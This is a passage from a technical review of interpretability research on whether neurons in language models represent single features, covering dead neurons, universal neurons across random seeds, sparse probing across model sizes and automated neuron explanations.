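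Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, followed this process in a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per layer. The share of first-layer neurons active somewhere in a batch of 8,192 tokens fell from 97% at the start of training to 13% at the end. Few neurons stopped activating during the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, but many did soon afterwards. Wild and Anderson take this as evidence that neurons don't die through random accidents. Fixing the inactive neurons at zero 50,000 steps into the million-step training run had no measurable effect on accuracy.

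Wild and Anderson then tested whether the first layer needed fewer neurons. They took a run in which that layer had ended up using 7,455 neurons and trained a new model with each layer cut to the number it had used. The new model's first layer used only 1,364 of its 7,455 neurons, and the model performed substantially worse. The number of neurons a layer uses is therefore a poor guide to how many it could use, which makes dead neurons weaker evidence of spare capacity. They suspect that only a certain share of the starting weights suits the features a layer learns.

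Their first layer also differs from OPT's early layers. About a third of the neurons that fired in a given text were active on at least 31% of its tokens, far too often to be detectors of single words. A layer can evidently have many dead neurons without having many neurons dedicated to single words.

Other results also suggest that inactivity needn't depend on the features in the text. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) found that most neurons are inactive on any given input even when the training data have random labels or random inputs. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), more than 30% of neurons were inactive in models trained with a penalty on activations at the recommended setting. Preliminary results in the same paper indicated that reducing dead neurons could improve performance.

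The 66-billion-parameter OPT model may be unusual even within its family. *GPTQ* (2022), which introduced a method for storing weights with fewer bits, found that larger OPT models were generally easier to compress, but this one was the exception. Its perplexity rose from 9.34 to 14.16 with 3-bit weights, while the 175-billion-parameter model's rose only from 8.34 to 8.68. The paper links the exception to dead units in the early layers. The 70% figure may therefore be partly specific to this model's training run.

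Dead neurons also occur in newer models with gated neurons. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) examined two models trained with the recent optimizer Muon. They counted a neuron as dead if both its activations and its updates were very small relative to other neurons in its layer. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the first layer's neurons were dead. In Rnj-1, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons were dead, nearly all in the first ten layers. Almost exactly the same neurons were dead on web text, code and mathematics, so they probably weren't specialised for one kind of text.

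Dewulf and colleagues traced the problem to how Muon calculates updates. Neurons with a weak training signal receive small updates, which can keep their signal weak. Making the updates equally large for every neuron in a layer eliminated the dead neurons in their models and lowered the loss. OPT predates Muon, so Muon can't explain its dead neurons, but the result shows that dead neurons can come from the optimizer rather than a lack of features to represent.

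The same change could help test the scarcity explanation. Researchers could train two models that differ only in the optimizer, one with dead neurons and one without, and compare how many unrelated phrases activate each working neuron. If a shortage of working neurons causes sharing, the model without dead neurons should have less of it. If sharing happens by accident or because it does little harm to performance, the difference should be smaller.

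## Neurons that recur across separately trained models

The OPT catalogue relies on a rule about tokens, so it can only find neurons that detect tokens and short phrases. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for meaningful neurons without deciding beforehand what they should detect. They compared models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, and searched for neurons that activate on the same inputs in every model.

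They expected these *universal neurons* to be monosemantic more often than other neurons. If two rare phrases share a neuron because of the starting weights, a training run with a different seed will probably pair each phrase with something else, and no neuron in the second model will match the shared one. A neuron dedicated to a useful feature should reappear, because the feature is just as useful in any model trained on the same text. The number of universal neurons would then be a rough estimate of how many neurons have a meaning on their own. Models that differ in data or architecture should have even fewer neurons in common, since a new seed is about the smallest change one can make to a model.

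### Measuring a match

The main experiments used GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, and GPT-2 medium, with 24 layers of 4,096. Other researchers had already trained five copies of each from different seeds. Gurnee and colleagues took one copy as the reference and recorded activations on 100 million tokens of The Pile. For each neuron $i$ in the reference model, they calculated the correlation with every neuron $j$, in any layer, of each other model $m$:

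$$\rho_{i,j}^{m} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v_i - \mu_i)(v_j - \mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $v$ is a neuron's activation, $\mu$ its mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall together, and 0 if they are unrelated. Storing every activation for two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so the researchers kept running totals of the activations, their squares and their products, which are enough to calculate the correlations.

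The best match among tens of thousands of neurons will look fairly good even by chance. As a baseline, the researchers found the best match among random mixtures of each layer's neurons, made in the same way as in the compound-word experiment. The *excess correlation* is the difference between the two best matches, averaged over the set $M$ of four other models:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{\,m}\right)$$

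The bar marks correlations with the mixtures. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

Suppose a neuron in model A is active on medical text, and the best matches in models B to E are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best neuron | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Best random mixture | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
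| Difference | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The excess correlation is 0.60, so the neuron is universal. If the mixtures had averaged 0.35, the excess would have been 0.45, and the neuron wouldn't have counted even with equally good matches. Mixtures can score that high when a property affects many neurons at once, as the language of a text probably does. Given equally good matches, neurons for widespread properties are therefore less likely to count as universal, although they are among the neurons that the toy models predict should be dedicated.

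A neuron with a correlation of 0.95 in one model and 0.30 in the other three would also fail, with an excess of about 0.26. Such cases seem uncommon. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation of a neuron's best match was on average only 0.049 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. For universal neurons, the average difference was 0.105.

### How many neurons are universal

About 1.3% of neurons in GPT-2 medium were universal (1,253 of 98,304), compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Shi, Han and colleagues point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the gap between the two GPT-2 models could come from the baseline, if the best random mixture improves faster with model size than the best neuron does.

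Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 has no principled basis, and the number of neurons that pass depends heavily on it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small at three points in training. At the last point, 2.41% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.6, 5.71% passed 0.5 and 11.33% passed 0.4. The method is therefore better for finding neurons worth studying than for counting how many are independently meaningful.

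### Weights and activations

For most neurons in a layer, the input to the GELU has a skew (a measure of how lopsided a distribution is) near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, the values for a bell curve. Universal neurons have much higher values of both, because their input is usually negative and occasionally very positive.

A detector for a single rare feature would behave this way. If its input had one value on 99% of tokens and a higher one on the remaining 1%, the skew would be about 10 and the kurtosis about 98. A neuron that adds up many small, unrelated influences would have an input distribution closer to a bell curve. But high skew and kurtosis only show that a neuron is rarely active, not that it responds to a single feature. A neuron that responds equally strongly to ten unrelated phrases, each ending at 0.1% of tokens, would have the same skew and kurtosis as the single-feature detector.

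Universal neurons also have large weights and strongly negative biases. Training penalised large weights (*weight decay*), so Gurnee and colleagues took large weights as a sign that a neuron is important. This is a loose guide, since they found that most of the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium were relatively uninteresting, mainly detectors for the marker at the start of a text.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues had interpreted this same pattern as a sign of superposition. Both interpretations can be right if superposition occurs in the residual stream and the neurons that read from it are monosemantic. They conflict only if the pattern is supposed to show that the neurons are shared between features.

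Universal neurons are also too few to explain why early layers show this pattern so much more than later ones. Pythia-160M, which both studies examined, has about 460 of them. Even if all were in the first three of its twelve layers, they would make up only 5% of the neurons there, and the weights of the other 95% could still reflect sharing.

### Families of universal neurons

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort the rest. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contains a digit, and measures how much the label reduces the variance of the neuron's activation $v$:

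$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid \text{no}) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid \text{yes})}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of tokens labelled yes. The score is 1 if the label determines the activation completely and 0 if it doesn't help at all. The most common families were:

- *Single-token neurons* are active on one word or word fragment, and most are in the first two layers. Some distinguish between "an" as a word, at the start of "anagram" and in the middle of "Gigantism".
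- *Letter neurons* are a special case of these. They are most active on a single letter and less so on tokens that begin with it. Universal neurons of this kind exist for 18 of the 26 letters.
- *Previous-token neurons* depend on the token before the current one, for example on whether it contains a comma. They are most common in layers 4 to 6.
- *Position neurons* depend on how far into the text a token is, and are concentrated in layers 0 to 2.
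- *Syntax neurons* respond to negation, plurals or particular verb forms, and occur throughout the model.
- *Topic neurons* respond to subjects or kinds of text, such as places in Japan, medical abstracts or text that isn't in English.

The topic neurons support the prediction that context features get their own neurons, and the single-token neurons resemble the token detectors in OPT. No family of neurons corresponds to compound words, but this is weak evidence about whether phrases share neurons, because the tests the researchers describe use the current or the previous token, not pairs. The tests also missed many topic neurons because topics are hard to label automatically.

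Some neurons are easier to describe by their effect on the model's prediction. Almost all universal neurons in later layers raise or lower the probability of a recognisable set of tokens. One raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and another lowers the probability of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. The neurons that lower probabilities are more active when the next token does belong to the set. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that they keep the model from being overconfident.

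Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has very large weights but barely changes which tokens are most likely. When the researchers fixed it at higher values, the residual stream grew larger, so the final normalisation scaled everything down more and the predicted probabilities became more even. The neuron apparently helps to set how confident the prediction is. This role is clear, but it doesn't fit well with the idea of a "feature" as a recognisable property of the input. The researchers found an even clearer example of such a neuron in GPT-2 small.

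### Detecting a token the model already has

Like the token detectors in OPT, single-token neurons seem redundant. A neuron that depends only on the current token adds the same vector whenever that token occurs, and the model could have included that vector in the token's embedding. The same argument applies to position neurons, because GPT-2 also learns an embedding for each position.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that single-token neurons extend the token vectors, which may not have room for all the information the model needs. GPT-2 medium has 50,257 tokens but only 1,024 dimensions, so the token vectors interfere with one another. A neuron with a threshold can remove the interference and respond to one token alone. A neuron can also respond to all the variants of a common word, such as the four tokens for "on", which differ in whether they have a capital and whether they have a preceding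 space.

GPT-2, like OPT, uses the same vector to represent a token in the input and to predict it as output. Adding information to the vector for "on" to help later layers would also affect when the model predicts "on". A neuron can add information about the current token without this side effect. If this is part of why single-token neurons form, they should be less common in Pythia, which has separate input and output vectors.

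### Near-duplicates

Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. Several neurons may respond to the same token, and 105 neurons respond to the marker at the start of a text. This seems wasteful, because one neuron with larger output weights could do the same job. Gurnee and colleagues offer five possible explanations:

1. Weight decay may make it cheaper to spread a job over several neurons. For ReLU neurons, however, this saving can disappear. A neuron whose input and output weight vectors both have length 2 incurs a penalty of $4 + 4 = 8$. Two neurons with lengths of $\sqrt{2}$ have the same combined effect and the same total penalty.
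2. Dropout, which sets random values to zero during training, can make backups useful. But these models applied dropout to the output of the MLP layer and not to individual neurons, so this explanation is weak.
3. Some duplicates may be left over from earlier in training, when they were useful.
4. The duplicates may share a common feature but also respond to different rare ones.
5. Each neuron may detect the same feature with its own errors, so that adding them together averages the errors out. With $n$ neurons and independent errors, the variance of the average falls to $1/n$.

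The researchers compared the neurons' weights and found very few literal duplicates, which they consider evidence for the last two explanations. If the neurons only average out errors, they can all be monosemantic, but if they respond to different rare features, they are polysemantic. One could distinguish these cases by looking at tokens where two near-duplicates disagree. Disagreement concentrated on particular phrases would suggest rare second features, while disagreement scattered over many tokens would suggest independent errors.

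### Universal neurons during training

Nandan and colleagues examined the five GPT-2 small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. The share of universal neurons was already 4.74% a quarter of the way through training, and rose to 5.56% at the halfway point and 5.71% at three quarters. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues reported, because Nandan and colleagues used only 5 million tokens and counted matches with each of the other models separately instead of averaging over them. In 5 million tokens, a neuron for something that occurs once in a million tokens is active about five times.

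More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. This share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5. Universal neurons therefore seem more stable than the German detectors that Quirke and colleagues followed in Pythia, most of which disappeared within a few checkpoints. However, the checkpoints in the German study came from much earlier in training, when neurons may change faster in general.

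Nandan and colleagues also ablated neurons by setting them to zero. Removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially and raised the loss. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer. Removing non-universal neurons had little effect. They conclude that universal neurons are core components of the model.

The comparison with non-universal neurons is hard to interpret because the paper describes the control group as all of them. That would be about 94% of the model's neurons, and it is difficult to believe that a model could lose that many with minimal damage. If the control group was a smaller sample, its size matters, and the paper doesn't state whether the two groups were equally large. Ablating the universal neurons gives a clearer result, which is that the group as a whole matters, although a few neurons in the first layer could account for much of the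 effect.

### Whether recurrence implies a single feature

A high correlation leaves room for rare second features. Suppose two neurons in different models respond equally strongly to the same main feature, and each also responds to other features that the second neuron ignores. If all the features are rare and $r$ is the combined frequency of the extra features relative to the main one, the correlation is about

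$$\rho \approx \frac{1}{1+r}$$

When the extra features are a tenth as frequent as the main one, the correlation is 0.91. When they are half as frequent, it is still 0.67, and the neurons count as universal if the baseline is below 0.17. Up to a third of a universal neuron's activity could then come from features that its counterparts don't share. This would fit the toy-model prediction that many neurons have one main feature and a tail of weaker ones.

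A neuron shared by several features could also recur with all of them if every model groups those features together. Features that occur together in the training text are the most likely to be grouped this way. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words in passages of internet text. The networks arranged the words according to which ones occurred together, so the interference between them often helped rather than causing errors.

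The arrangement of features in superposition can be nearly the same in every training run. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks to represent seven classes in two dimensions. Different seeds produced very different arrangements when the inputs for the classes were independent, but almost identical ones when neighbouring classes tended to be active together. In image classifiers, the pattern of interference between classes also recurred across seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, and related classes such as cats and dogs had similar directions.

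These experiments weaken the assumption that sharing is arbitrary and would differ between models, but they don't show that shared neurons recur, because they concern directions in layers without a privileged basis. The argument from universality works best for unrelated features that seldom occur together, such as "prime factors" and "International Coven". It is weaker for features with a statistical connection, especially since all five copies of each GPT-2 model learned from the same text. A neuron that recurs in models trained on different datasets would be better evidence, because accidental connections in one dataset would be less likely to appear in the other.

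### Meaningful neurons without a match

It is even less safe to infer that the other 95% to 99% of neurons have no clear meaning, because one model may have a single neuron for a feature that another model divides among several. If a rare on-off feature has one neuron in the first model and $n$ neurons in the second, each covering an equal share of cases, the highest correlation between the first model's neuron and any of the $n$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing the feature between two neurons gives 0.71, which can still pass the threshold. Dividing it among four gives 0.5, which can't pass once the baseline is subtracted, even though all five neurons could be monosemantic.

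Neurons for rare features may also be less likely to match across models because the models' predictions differ more on rare tokens. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models trained from different seeds and found that their predictions converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words than on infrequent tokens and content words.

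Models can perform the same computation without having matching neurons. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes three one-layer transformers trained from different seeds to predict a sequence that moves randomly between four states. Each had a three-dimensional subspace that was necessary and sufficient for its performance. The three subspaces represented the same dynamics in different coordinates, so a search for matching coordinates could miss the similarity.

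Gurnee and colleagues found patterns that recur across models without a one-to-one match between neurons. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become more common after the middle of the model, but neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber them near the end. In the two GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M, almost all very frequently active neurons have output weights pointing nearly opposite to their input weights. These neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the layers and have low excess correlation. The researchers don't know what they do.

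Results from one newer model also suggest that useful neurons are far more common than universal ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. At 256,000 units, about 93% of the layer's neurons had at least one transcoder unit with closely matching weights. When they trained transcoders from two seeds, most of the units that appeared in both corresponded to single neurons, except at the largest size, where about half did. Only the transcoders' seeds varied, so the result can't show whether Gemma's neurons would reappear if Gemma were retrained. A matching unit also doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic.

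Repeating the search for universal neurons on newer models would require a different measure, because most newer models use gated neurons. A gated neuron multiplies two quantities, each of which can be positive or negative, so there are four sign combinations. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) recorded the strongest examples of each combination for neurons in OLMo-7B, an open model. One neuron in the last layer was clearly connected to the word "again" only when both quantities were negative. These activations were much smaller than the neuron's largest ones, so they would barely affect a correlation over all tokens. Calculating a separate correlation for each combination would show whether this behaviour recurs in other models.

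## What changes with model size

In the toy models, whether features share neurons depends on the ratio of features to neurons, and a larger model has more of both. In Scherlis and colleagues' account, a feature competing with about 10,000 others for 2,048 neurons gets its own neuron if it is at least about five times as important as the rest. That threshold stays the same if the numbers of features and neurons both double, but rises to about seven times if the neurons double and the features triple. The researchers who built the SoLU models also suggested that making a model bigger may not reduce polysemanticity, because more capable models may have more features to represent.

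*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) tested this in small networks on tasks made up of clauses, which stand in for features. The experiment added neurons by splitting existing ones, while keeping the number of non-zero parameters fixed. The extra neurons generally helped more when the task had more clauses, and often helped less when the network already had many neurons. Researchers can't set the number of features in a language model, so they have to measure the effect of size.

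### Probes on seven model sizes

Gurnee and colleagues ran the same labelled texts through all seven Pythia models, which have between 12,288 and 524,288 neurons. They used adaptive thresholding to reduce the number of neurons in each probe from $k = 256$ to $k = 1$, and averaged the best layer's F1 score over the features in each collection. A model concentrates a feature in fewer neurons if small probes do nearly as well as large ones.

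| Features | Change in larger models |
|---|---|
| Programming languages, facts about people | More concentrated |
| Part of speech, compound words | Hardly any change |
| Some simple spelling and spacing features | Less concentrated than in the smallest models |

On average, features were concentrated in fewer neurons in larger models, but individual features followed this trend much less regularly. Some had a clearly corresponding neuron only in models above a certain size. Many stayed the same across sizes, or gained and lost such a neuron with no obvious pattern.

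Part of the average increase may come from having more neurons to choose from. If the scores of individual neurons followed a bell curve, the best of 12,288 neurons would be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 524,288 about 4.7, even if nothing else had changed. Gurnee and colleagues compared their probes with probes on $k$ random mixtures of neurons, but that baseline doesn't correct for the number of neurons because they didn't search for the best mixtures. However, having more neurons to choose from can't explain why some collections changed and others didn't.

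The result for compound words is also weaker than it looks. Single neurons already did so well on those examples that there was little room for improvement. All the compounds were common, so the sweep can't show how larger models represent rare phrases.

### Features learned in order of usefulness

Gurnee and colleagues propose two mechanisms to explain these differences. One is the quantization model, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, developed to explain why a model's loss falls so predictably with size. It has three assumptions:

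1. Predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called *quanta*, and a model either has a given quantum or lacks it.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. A larger model gets further down the same list.
3. The frequency with which text calls for each quantum follows a power law. The $k$th quantum is useful on a fraction of examples proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

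If every quantum takes up $C$ parameters, a model with $N$ parameters learns about $N/C$ of them. The gap between the loss and its lowest possible value then shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha \approx 0.083$ on the six smallest of the seven Pythia models they tested; the largest didn't fit the curve. With that value, a model with ten times as many parameters learns ten times as many quanta, and the rarest of them is about 12 times rarer, but the gap shrinks by only 17%.

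On this account, even the smallest Pythia model has learned parts of speech and common compounds, so their representation need not change in larger models. Facts about people and some context features come later in the order of learning and get a neuron only in larger models. This fits the sweeps, although Gurnee and colleagues proposed it after seeing them. It also doesn't explain why a newly learned quantum, which is a skill and not a neuron, should get its own neuron instead of a share in many.

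Larger models may even be more crowded, with more quanta per neuron. The largest Pythia model has 43 times as many neurons as the smallest, but about 340 times as many parameters outside the token embeddings, because each neuron in a wider model has more weights. If quanta increase in proportion to parameters, the largest model has about eight times as many quanta per neuron as the smallest.

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial problem with 500 tasks, some much more frequent than others. Each task was to decide whether three particular bits in a string add up to an even or odd number. Networks with more neurons learned more of the tasks, roughly in order of frequency. For each task, networks below a rough threshold size failed and larger ones succeeded, while the total loss fell smoothly as networks grew.

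Language models fit the quantization model less neatly. On most tokens, Pythia's loss improved at several model sizes, which the quantization model can explain only if those tokens depend on several quanta. The researchers also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered for predicting them, hoping that each group would correspond to a quantum. The group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, against a predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this is weak support. They think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

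### Broad neurons that split into narrower ones

The other mechanism is *neuron splitting*, in which a larger model has several specific neurons where a smaller one has a single broad neuron. The SoLU researchers noticed, for instance, that one of their small models had a neuron for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3".

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the effect on probes with text in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for all of it. A larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, for constants in Python code and for people shouting on the internet. Suppose these make up 50%, 30% and 20% of capitalised tokens, and every neuron detects its own feature perfectly. The F1 scores in ordinary text would then be as follows:

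| Label | Small model, best neuron | Larger model, best neuron | Larger model, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Abbreviation in capitals | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A researcher comparing the two models would conclude that the larger one spreads a feature over more neurons if they probed for "all capitals", but over fewer if they probed for abbreviations. The larger model's neurons are just as monosemantic and more specific, so comparisons across sizes need labels at more than one level of detail.

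The capitals example is hypothetical, but Gurnee and colleagues suggest a way to look for real cases. A researcher could take a broad neuron in a small model and train a sparse probe to predict its activation from a few neurons in a larger one. If the neuron has split, the summed activations of a few narrow neurons should reproduce the broad neuron's activation, and each narrow neuron should be active on a different part of the broad neuron's range.

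As models grow, newly learned features make one-neuron probes more accurate, while feature splitting makes them less accurate. Both may therefore be occurring in a collection of features whose average probe accuracy stays the same.

### Neurons shared between model families

Counting neurons that recur in different models avoids having to choose labels. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families, at sizes from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. For each pair of models, they recorded activations on about 10 million tokens and matched two neurons if each was the other's most correlated counterpart. These families differ in architecture and training data, unlike copies of one model trained from different seeds.

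The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. The totals ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million, and over that range an exponent of 0.6 would give about ten times as many matched neurons but reduce their share of all neurons to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks had very few matches and did not show this trend.

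Dravid and colleagues also found that the matched neurons became more selective and more monosemantic in larger models, while the rest remained less selective. More of the matched neurons in larger models were specialised for areas such as code and mathematics. To explain this, they built a model like that of Scherlis and colleagues, in which the importance of features falls off as a power of their rank. In this model, only the most important features get neurons largely to themselves, and those neurons are the ones that recur. As the network grows, more features get their own neuron, but the number of features that share neurons grows faster.

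If this is right, both halves of the theory hold, because larger models have more dedicated neurons in absolute terms and a larger proportion of shared ones. But the explanation assumes superposition at every size, so its good fit to the data is not independent evidence of superposition. The share may also fall because two large models split the same broad feature in different ways, in which case their narrow neurons would match poorly even if all of them were monosemantic.

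### Explanations written by language models

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an automated method to measure how well a short description predicts each neuron's activity, covering all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 received texts that strongly activate a neuron and wrote a description of what activates it. A second copy of GPT-4 received only the description and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

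Most explanations scored poorly. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the explanation accounted for more than half of the variance (a correlation above about 0.7) for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Just over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI's researchers described most of these as not very interesting. Scores also fell sharply when they applied the method to larger models, which they suggested might be because later layers are harder to explain.

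The drop in scores may mean that larger models have more polysemantic neurons, but a low score can also mean that the neuron represents one thing that is hard to put into words, that GPT-4 missed the pattern, or that it predicted the activations badly from a good explanation. GPT-4 wrote the explanations for every model, so a change of explainer can't account for the drop. However, it may be worse at describing the more abstract features of larger models.

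Later results show that the score depends heavily on the method. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, they generated 25 candidate descriptions of its positive activations and 25 of its negative ones, and kept the best of each. On a sample of 100 neurons, these descriptions averaged 0.61 when a model trained for the purpose predicted the activations, and 0.38 when a general-purpose model did. Descriptions by a human expert averaged 0.55 and 0.34. The neurons and descriptions were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the predicting model.

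The average in the GPT-2 study was 0.151. Llama is about five times as large as GPT-2 XL, so anyone who compared only the published averages would conclude that larger models are easier to explain. Scores fell with depth in GPT-2, but in Llama they fell only until layer 11 and then rose.

There is also evidence that the scores partly reflect the neurons themselves. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes an experiment in which Bills and colleagues optimised directions in one layer of GPT-2 to raise their explanation scores. These directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 could therefore explain some directions well, so its limitations alone don't account for the neurons' low scores. The optimisation does, however, bias the comparison in favour of the directions.

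A high score doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested 300 of the top-scoring GPT-2 explanations by checking whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fit its explanation and on no others. The mean F1 was 0.56. Some of the difference between the high scores and this result comes from scoring on strong activations, which Choi and colleagues also mostly did.

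Another problem is that one description has to cover everything a neuron does. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead sorts a neuron's strongest activations into groups and writes a separate explanation for each. Applied to models of different sizes, this method could help distinguish neurons with several clear meanings from neurons for which the explainer finds none.

### Sizes and architectures tested so far

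The evidence on different types of neuron comes from different kinds of experiment, so it is hard to separate the effect of model size from the effect of architecture.

| Nonlinearity | Models | Largest size (parameters) | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Pythia | 6.9 billion | Sparse probes for over 100 features |
| GELU | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Explanations of every neuron |
| ReLU | OPT | 66 billion | Detectors for tokens and n-grams |
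| Gated | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Explanations of every neuron |
| Gated | Llama 2 | 70 billion | Overlap between words and meanings |
| Several types | Pythia, GPT-2, OPT, Qwen-2.5 | About 30 billion | Neurons shared between families |

Only the Pythia experiment measured how many neurons a probe needs for the same features across many model sizes. Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic findings to hold for models like GPT-4, but noted that they had studied only yes-or-no features in a single model family trained on one dataset. Their largest model was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of 2023. Other effects of size, such as the shrinking impact of ablating one neuron and the many inactive neurons in the largest OPT model, were each seen in only one family and may be specific to it.

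Gerstner and Schütze found that what a gated neuron detects can depend on whether its value is positive or negative, so a researcher using one-neuron probes would have to test the two cases separately.

Architecture can also change how concentrated features are at a fixed model size. Bills and colleagues obtained better explanations from models trained with other activation functions. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models in which each neuron connects to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages spreading a concept across more neurons than necessary. In these models, the groups of units that perform a given task were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss.

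The experiments in the table all used dense models, in which every neuron in a layer processes every token. Mixture-of-experts models divide each MLP layer into many smaller blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Sparse probing has not yet established how these models arrange features, and the toy models suggest that routing could either concentrate a feature in one neuron or spread it over many. If a feature is present on 0.1% of tokens and all of those tokens go to one expert that processes a 64th of the text, the feature has a density of 6.4% within that expert, which makes a dedicated neuron more likely. But if the tokens go to several experts, each expert has to detect the feature separately, and a probe on the whole layer would find it spread over many neurons. A fair test would therefore probe each expert separately, using only the tokens it receives, and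 compare the results with those from a dense model trained on the same text.

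## Measuring whether frequency and importance decide the outcome

The toy models use a feature's density and importance to predict whether it gets its own neuron. None of the main neuron studies measured both across the features it examined. Gurnee and colleagues expected context features to have dedicated neurons because such features "seem quite important", and they described much of their analysis as ad hoc. Voita and colleagues counted the tokens that have detectors but did not measure how often those tokens occur. The contrast between compound words and context features fits the theory, but it could have another cause.

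### Counting how often a feature occurs

The density of a phrase is the number of times it occurs in the training text divided by the number of tokens. Pythia's training text, The Pile, is public, so researchers can count phrases directly. If a phrase occurs $c$ times in a sample, the count has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{c}$. A phrase that occurs once in 10 million tokens appears about 30 times in 300 million, which gives an error of about 18%. An error of this size hardly matters when the phrases differ in frequency by a factor of a thousand.

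Deciding what to count causes larger errors. "Social security" and "Social Security" are different token sequences, and a neuron may respond to only one of them. A search for a word also finds uses of it with other meanings. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, counted mentions of chemical elements by searching for their names, so their count for lead includes uses of the verb "lead".

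Measuring how often a context feature occurs requires a classifier to label the text, and the frequency depends on whether tokens or documents are counted. French might make up one token in a thousand but occur in one document in five hundred, because some documents only quote it. Density in the toy models is the probability that a feature is active on a given input, and the closest equivalent in a language model is the share of tokens.

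### Estimating importance without assuming a neuron

If representing a feature reduces the loss by $g$ on average each time the feature occurs, and the feature has density $p$, the total benefit per token of text is

$$B = p\,g$$

Suppose French has a density $p$ of 0.1% and detecting it saves $g$ = 0.05 nats per French token, for a total benefit $B$ of 0.00005 nats per token of text. A phrase with a density of 1 in 100,000 that saves 2 nats per occurrence has a total benefit of 0.00002. The totals are similar, although the phrase is 100 times rarer and saves 40 times more per occurrence. A test of the theory needs $p$ and $g$ separately, because $B$ already includes the density.

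The obvious way to estimate $g$, ablating the feature's neuron and measuring the increase in loss, works only if the feature has its own neuron. Suppose two features are equally useful, and losing either would increase the loss by 1 nat per occurrence. One has a dedicated neuron, so ablating that neuron increases the loss by 1 nat. The other is spread evenly over ten neurons, so ablating the best of them might increase the loss by only 0.1 nats. A researcher would conclude that the shared feature is ten times less important, and would wrongly take this as evidence that unimportant features share neurons. Ablating a shared neuron also damages the other features that use it.

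Ablating a single neuron measures how much the model relies on that neuron, which can change while the feature stays equally useful. During training, the effect of ablating the German neuron that Quirke and colleagues followed grew from 0.4% to more than 10% on German text, even though German had not become 25 times more useful for predicting the next word.

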